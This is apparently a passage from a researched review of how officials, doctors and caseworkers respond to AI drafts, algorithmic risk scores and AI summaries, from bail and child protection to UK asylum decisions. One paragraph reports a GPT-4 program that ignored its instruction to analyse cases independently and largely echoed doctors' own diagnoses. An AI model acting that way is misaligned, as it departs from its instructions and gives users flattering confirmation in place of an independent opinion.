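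Some related evidence comes from language models acting as reviewers. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to look for security flaws in code and gave them notes from another program, some of them false. A false assurance that the code contained a necessary check reduced the share of real flaws the models found by up to 19 percentage points. The best-performing instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, seemed to help at first but failed on new code.

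Checking each note in a separate step worked better. It raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points when the assurances were false, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. In an earlier trial that turned the notes into a checklist, the model judged only five or six of 30 pairs of code samples correctly, compared with 10 without the notes, because it called more code safe after using the checklist. People may respond differently, but an office shouldn't assume that a checklist will make its reviewers more critical.

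### Answering before the AI's suggestion appears

Zana Buçinca and colleagues popularized forced first answers among researchers with a 2021 experiment. They used the term cognitive forcing for measures that make people think before they can accept a suggestion. The 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These measures reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

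The AI systems of 2021 were much weaker than today's, so the reduction matters less now than how reviewers treat good suggestions. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of animals. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A common objection to answering first is that it takes longer, but it didn't slow these radiologists down. The sample was small, however.

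Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the drafts are right. In the earlier example, where drafts were 85% accurate, the draft alone was right in 255 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer alone was right in 105. Suppose the reviewer follows the draft in 80% of the cases in each group, and the office then requires reviewers to answer before seeing the draft.

| Effect of answering first | Right drafts lost | Wrong drafts resisted | Change in correct decisions |
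|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 70% of right drafts and 50% of wrong ones | 25.5 | 31.5 | +6 |
| Follows 70% of right drafts and 60% of wrong ones | 25.5 | 21 | −4.5 |

To break even, the measure has to reduce acceptance of wrong drafts by about 2.4 times as many percentage points as it reduces acceptance of right ones (255 / 105). If only 60% of the drafts were right, the ratio would be about 0.6 (180 / 280), and even a fairly indiscriminate measure would help. Measures therefore have to be more selective as drafts improve.

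This calculation gives all errors equal weight. If wrongly rejecting a tenant's complaint does three times as much harm as wrongly upholding one, the office might accept a small loss of accuracy to catch more wrongful rejections. It could also require officers to give their own answer first only when the draft rejects a complaint, though they would soon learn that being asked meant the draft was a rejection.

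### When the AI gives the first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI program's diagnoses either before or after giving their own. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The program was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for the study. Doctors who answered first used ordinary medical references and could revise their answers after seeing the program's. The program also compared its diagnoses with the doctor's and commented on both.

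| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better in both orders than they did unaided. The three-percentage-point difference between the orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient. This result needs to be replicated because it was only one of several comparisons.

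The doctors may still have been anchored, despite this result. The program scored higher than the unaided doctors, so staying close to its answer was usually a good idea, and an experiment with such an accurate program was unlikely to show the harm a wrong first opinion can do. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who received a second opinion improved their scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12. According to the trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers reminded all the doctors that the program could make mistakes, so the trial had no unwarned group for comparison.

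The trial also found that the doctors' answers influenced the program's. In the second-opinion group, the doctors pasted their own answers into the program along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the program's list included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received those answers, compared with 3% when it analysed the same cases without them.

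A doctor who gets this kind of second opinion may feel reassured by an answer that partly repeats their own. Developers could avoid the problem by having the program finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer. The doctor could still answer first, since neither needs to see the other's work.

### Whether reviewers cling to their own first answer

Reviewers who must answer before seeing the draft could anchor on their own answer and resist a good draft. Academics often complain that this happens in peer review at computer science conferences, where reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then change the score. Reviewers seldom change their scores, and at one large conference in 2016 they did so in only 9.8% of reviews. But this doesn't prove that they anchor on their first scores, because many replies may give them no good reason to change their minds.

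Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, designed a randomised trial to separate the two explanations. They asked 108 researchers, all with a doctorate or working towards one, to review an invented paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw the working animation, in which the paper's method improved a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other group saw a frozen frame that showed an improvement of only 0.02. After the second group submitted their scores, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues told them that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the working version and let them revise their scores.

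If the reviewers anchored to their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below the control group's. Liu and colleagues measured this as the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen revised score, counting ties as half. A value of 0.50 means no difference.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the paper's evaluation of its method | 0.64 (p = 0.0096) | 0.49 (p = 0.61) |
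| Overall score | 0.59 (p = 0.058) | 0.50 (p = 0.61) |

The gap disappeared, although the researchers had predicted it wouldn't. This is good evidence that experts can revise a written judgment when they learn it rested on faulty information, but weaker evidence that they never stay attached to their first judgment. With two groups of about 54, the values after the correction have a margin of error of about ±0.11. The overall scores also differed so little at the start that the trial could have missed some remaining attachment to them.

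The reviewers could also change their minds easily, because the researchers blamed a technical fault and nobody had to admit to having misjudged the paper. Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in an earlier version of *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* that they wanted a clear, objective correction. A draft that differs from a housing officer's first answer, by contrast, is only another opinion about the same file. The officer might reasonably keep the first answer, or might keep it out of pride, and the trial doesn't show which is more common.

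Some people change their answers after seeing opinions that contain no new facts. In an experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers updated their scores after seeing scores from fictitious other reviewers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. People usually kept their first answer, but the AI still had a substantial influence.

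First answers may also become less independent the longer reviewers work with an AI. The participants in the faces experiment became more biased as they worked with the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had classified tissue images with help from a biased program later made the same kind of errors without it. An office that starts asking for first answers after years of using drafts may therefore get answers shaped by those earlier drafts. An office would learn more by collecting some unaided decisions before it introduces drafts.

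## Officials working with algorithmic risk scores

Studies that isolate an algorithm's influence on officials, mostly in American courts and child welfare offices, have generally found smaller effects than override rates suggest. The published rates are often very low, and critics take them as proof that the algorithm effectively determines the decision. Public agencies can usually report only how often officials override the algorithm, because few recorded the decisions their staff made before they had one.

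Most of these algorithms use past records to produce a risk score, which estimates the likelihood of a bad outcome, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home. The algorithms are usually fairly simple statistical formulas, not language models.

### Low override rates in Spain and Poland

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer answers questions about the case, the program assigns a risk level, and the level determines the woman's protection, from an occasional discreet check to an alarm button. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing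 the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure and concludes that an algorithm is in effect making the decision. Spanish officials also gave a figure of about 95% to the New York Times, whose investigation appears in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). All three figures may come from the same measurement, so the repetition doesn't make the result more reliable.

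In Catalonia, prison staff interview inmates every six months and enter their findings into RisCanvi, which rates the risk of violent reoffending and four other outcomes. About 100 of its 750 daily users are validators, who confirm or change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* cites a Catalan official as saying that the validators' rating matches the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases.

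Polish job centres used a similar system from 2014 to 2019, according to the digital rights publication GISWatch. The German research institute HIIG reports that the program combined eight facts from a person's registration with 15 interview answers to assign one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could apply for. Official figures reported at the time showed that clerks changed fewer than one profile in 100. The sociologist Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska has found evidence that these clerks relied too much on the system, according to *Human in the loop*, an Austrian Academy of Sciences announcement of a seminar on her research. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) attributes the way staff oversee such systems to policy, organisational and professional factors as well as the technology.

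### Why a low override rate doesn't prove influence

In the Dane County bail trial, most of the agreement between the judge and the formula also occurred when the judge didn't see the recommendation. In Spain and Poland, officials supply much of the information that the program uses, which is another reason to expect agreement. A Catalan psychologist who thinks an inmate is dangerous will probably record answers that raise the rating, and then has no reason to override it. An official could even change the answers until the program gives the desired result. The records would then show perfect agreement, even though the program hadn't influenced the official's decision.

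The Catalan tool also seems to be about as accurate as human experts, according to the computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, whose group has studied it. Equally accurate assessments of risk will often agree. But he adds that the tool tends to be more lenient than the experts. They would presumably have disagreed with it in some cases, so the 95% may include some decisions that the tool swayed in the inmates' favour.

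Whether a low override rate does harm depends on how accurate the ratings are. According to a 2014 official report, RisCanvi had rated 77% of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the inmates rated medium or high did not reoffend. Together, these figures imply that the same was true of about 95% of those rated low. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, similarly concludes that both Spanish systems are good at identifying low risk but much weaker on high risk. Validators who accept a low rating will therefore usually be right, but those who accept a high one may keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended.

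A judicial review of 98 killings of women found that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims as at negligible or low risk. Nobody knows whether the officers who accepted those ratings would have seen the danger without a score. Martínez Garay urges caution in criticizing the ratings because such killings are so rare that any system will miss some.

Officers raise the risk level even less often when they feel overworked, according to Eticas's findings as reposted by the AI Incident Database. This is better evidence that officers check too little, because a heavier workload doesn't make the women safer. The drop in overrides therefore suggests that officers are examining the ratings less. Eticas acknowledges, however, that its sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

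### Judges who often depart from the score

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges would have released about 90% of defendants without money bail if they had followed the recommendations, but they released fewer than a third this way at the first bail decision. Judges changed their practice when the law took effect, then gradually returned to their old habits.

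*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that, among defendants with moderate risk scores, Kentucky judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Two people who get the same algorithmic recommendation can therefore have different outcomes if officials decide when to follow it.

Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated the effect of the recommendation separately from that of the score, which was possible because judges had received an explicit recommendation in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made judges considerably more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases. So Kentucky's judges rejected most recommendations but were still influenced by them. An override rate, whether high or low, doesn't prove that judges are independent or deferential.

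Albright's explanation is the criticism judges expect, rather than anchoring. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect less criticism if an official recommendation supported the release. The recommendation may change how much risk the judge is willing to take without changing the judge's opinion of the defendant. If so, warning judges about bias would do nothing, because they haven't misjudged the case.

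In Virginia, judges who sentence people for certain nonviolent crimes see a score meant to help them keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. Yet neither imprisonment nor reoffending measurably fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants despite the high scores their age gives them.

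These departures are not necessarily all errors. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges also consider them less to blame, and the score measures only the risk. No one can call an override a mistake without knowing that the official was also judging only the risk of reoffending.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

In the first analysis of the Dane County trial, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that showing the judge the recommendation had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behavior. They found tentative signs that the recommendation made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the formula rated as risky. These effects would partly cancel out, which may be why agreement with the formula rose while overall severity hardly changed.

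Ben-Michael and colleagues later found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that the formula alone would generally have done worse than the judge. On that evidence, the judge was right not to follow the formula more closely.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which also concerns bail. Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have offended if released, so they developed a statistical method that compares judges who release different shares of similar defendants. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed to use relevant information that it lacked, while the other judges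 overreacted to striking details.

The two results are compatible, because the Dane County trial tested a single judge and a simple formula. If judges differ as much as Angelova and her colleagues found, a study of one judge is weak evidence about the others. A court that discouraged all overrides would improve most judges' decisions but make the best judges' worse.

### When the displayed score was wrong

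A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test of whether officials notice bad scores. When someone there reports suspected child abuse or neglect, call screeners see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home, and decide whether to investigate. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise. Some time after introducing the tool, the county discovered that the fault had caused errors in some of the inputs, so screeners had seen wrong scores in some cases.

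In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a fault that had caused screeners to see some incorrect scores. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones displayed. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could read the allegation and the family's records, which apparently gave them enough evidence to doubt some of the scores.

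The test was fairly easy for screeners because many of the errors were small, and a wrong score usually still gave a reasonable idea of the risk. Screeners might have done worse with scores that were badly wrong but plausible.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examined the same fault and found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for wrong scores. It also shows that overrides are easy to misread. At most score values, screeners sent different shares of Black and white children's cases for investigation, a gap the paper attributes to how often the fault affected each group and to other features of the cases. For example, if the program had understated the risk to more children in one group, screeners who corrected for this would have investigated that group more often at the same displayed score, and so would have looked prejudiced.

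### Randomised trials in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial covering 4,681 families that randomly varied whether teams deciding on investigations could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. Access to the score reduced later harm to children and halved the differences in harm by race, gender and family income. It also reduced the excess investigation of Black children with low scores.

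*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. The children had fewer maltreatment reports afterwards, and the trial found no sign of larger racial disparities.

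These results are the best field evidence for the view that following a suggestion is mostly reasonable. The scores changed decisions mainly where they were most informative, and children seem to have benefited. The drop in reports may overstate the drop in maltreatment, though, because a child in foster care also has fewer chances to be reported as maltreated at home.

Effects across whole regions look smaller. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) used data from 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment by around 1%. Most of the reduction was among children at fairly low risk and among Hispanic and Black children. Counties chose whether to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the trials.

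### What caseworkers said about the scores

Agencies rarely record how officials talk about an algorithm while deciding. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly given some teams access to a new tool that scored each child's risk of removal from home within two years. At the time, children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

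The teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached a view before they opened the score. On average, they spent about 12 minutes on each report.

When a score matched what caseworkers had already decided, they noted the agreement and went on to the next case. Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of anyone questioning such a score. When the score didn't match, caseworkers usually looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. This resembles the selective adherence that researchers tested for in experiments with Dutch officials, except that the caseworkers were defending a view of one family, not a stereotype about a group.

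Some of their reasons were good. The tool used 460 pieces of information from past records but nothing from the new report, so it couldn't account for a fresh injury or a recent divorce. One team decided against investigating a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them. Other reasons were guesses, such as when caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, though the tool didn't use them.

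The teams had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One team that couldn't decide whether to investigate opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. A caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which might have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both times a high score led the team to act on a report it had planned to set aside. In one, an allegation of physical abuse, a score of 16 led the team to reconsider whether it had dismissed the child's cuts too quickly, though the score added no facts about them. In the other case, a score of 20 prompted the team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family.

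The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate was imprecise. Their figures suggest that the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 63% lower to 79% higher for a child who scored 10 points higher. The county's larger randomised trial, which compared teams with and without access to the score, is better evidence of its influence. Teams who saw the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to set aside low-risk ones.

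The transcripts fit the view that people give suggestions too little weight once they have an opinion to defend. But these caseworkers had just started using the tool, had been taught little about how it worked, and knew that researchers were recording them. The order of the meeting probably mattered too. The score had a clearer effect in Northampton County, where it came with the case records, although the tool, the staff and the decisions also differed there.

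### How a score differs from a draft

An official who sees a risk score of 12 still has to decide what it means for the family, choose what to do and write down the reasons. A draft already contains the decision and the reasons, so the official can finish the case by approving it.

This difference may help explain why override rates vary so much. In the table, officials departed least from the algorithm where its output would take effect unless they changed it.

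| System | What happens if the official adds nothing | How often officials departed from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | The assigned profile stands | Under 1% of cases |
| VioGén | The assigned risk level stands | About 5% |
| Dane County bail | No decision until the judge makes one | About 25% when the judge saw the recommendation |
| Kentucky bail | No decision until the judge makes one | More than half of cases |
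| Douglas County child welfare | The team's own first decision stands | Teams changed only two decisions after seeing the score |

The systems differ in many other ways, including who supplies the information, so the table can't prove that the default caused the difference. But the difference fits the laboratory finding that people who run out of time keep the answer already in place. A draft letter would belong at the top of the table.

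A draft also hides uncertainty that a score reveals. The Douglas County caseworkers could see that a score of 8 or 12 was not very informative, so they relied on their own judgment. A language model drafting a reply to the tenant whose heating failed will write a firm, fluent letter whether the case is clear or finely balanced, so the housing officer has no signal like a middling score that the draft deserves little weight.

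The most important difference between a score and a draft may be that a draft gives reasons. When a score seemed wrong, the caseworkers had to argue for or against an investigation themselves, and in doing so they brought up facts that the tool lacked. An official with a draft already has an argument to use, and anyone who later reads the letter will find reasons in it whether or not the official thought of them. But good reasons in a draft could also help an official notice that their first view was wrong, which a number alone can't do.

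The field evidence on scores is therefore a poor guide to how much drafts influence officials, and probably understates it. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same recommendation as a number, a one-line verdict or a complete letter, and comparing how often each format changes the decision.

### AI summaries in asylum and safeguarding cases

British agencies have begun using language models to summarise evidence, while officials still write the decisions. A summary can influence a decision by leaving things out, even though it proposes no answer. In GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, the public sector practitioner Karl Hopkins argues that a plausible summary can change the meaning of the whole record, and that everyone who handles the case later may rely on it.

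The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested a tool that summarises interview transcripts, some of them more than 50 pages long. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases handled with the tool to 95 handled without it. Staff with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% saving. Quality checkers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups, but the evaluation gives neither the proportions nor the number of decisions checked.

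The pilot was too small to rule out a substantial influence on outcomes. If about half of claims succeeded, a comparison of 334 cases with 95 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The evaluation reports no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but that comparison involves even fewer cases.

The Home Office interviewed 11 staff members to check for over-reliance, and none thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because most of the estate agents in the listing-price experiment also denied using the price, and few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the agent that had steered their choices.

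Specialists also checked every summary before the staff saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore measured the effect of checked summaries, whereas most are now used unchecked. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, reports that experts checked only 0.3% of summaries between April 2026, when the Home Office extended the tool to all asylum caseworkers, and July. It also reports that these checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had, and that the government plans no independent audit. Open Rights Group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, but the Home Office could resolve doubts about these findings by publishing its own figures.

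The minister Alex Norris told Parliament that staff cannot use the tool to decide a claim, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). His answer does not address what influences the decision. Lawyers commissioned by the campaign group Open Rights Group make a similar point. According to the immigration law site EIN, they stress that the tools write new text for the official to consider, whereas an index would only point to the original. In their *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), they also say that no one has adequately assessed the effect on decision quality.

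Even less is public about the Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults in the UK. In October 2026 it published a transparency record for a tool that summarises the evidence when an employer or another body refers someone to it. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. When caseworkers first open a case that arrived through the online portal, they see the summary, with citations to the original documents. About 16 caseworkers do the initial sorting and receive about 1,200 cases a month, or three or four each per working day. That gives them about two hours per case if they do nothing else, so they may have time to read many of the files in full.

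The DBS tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. The record lists undue reliance on the summaries as a risk, with training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a compulsory review of the source material as remedies. It gives no accuracy figure. The DBS has not published how often the summaries omit something important, how often caseworkers correct them, or whether caseworkers send different cases forward when they have a summary. It could answer the last question fairly easily. If it withheld the summary from a random half of cases for six months, it could estimate the effect on the share sent forward to within about two percentage points.

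Illingworth worries most about omissions. A caseworker can check a statement in the summary by clicking on its citation, but can find a page the program missed only by reading the whole file. The DBS requires caseworkers to review the source material, but it has not published how thoroughly they do so now that they see a summary first.
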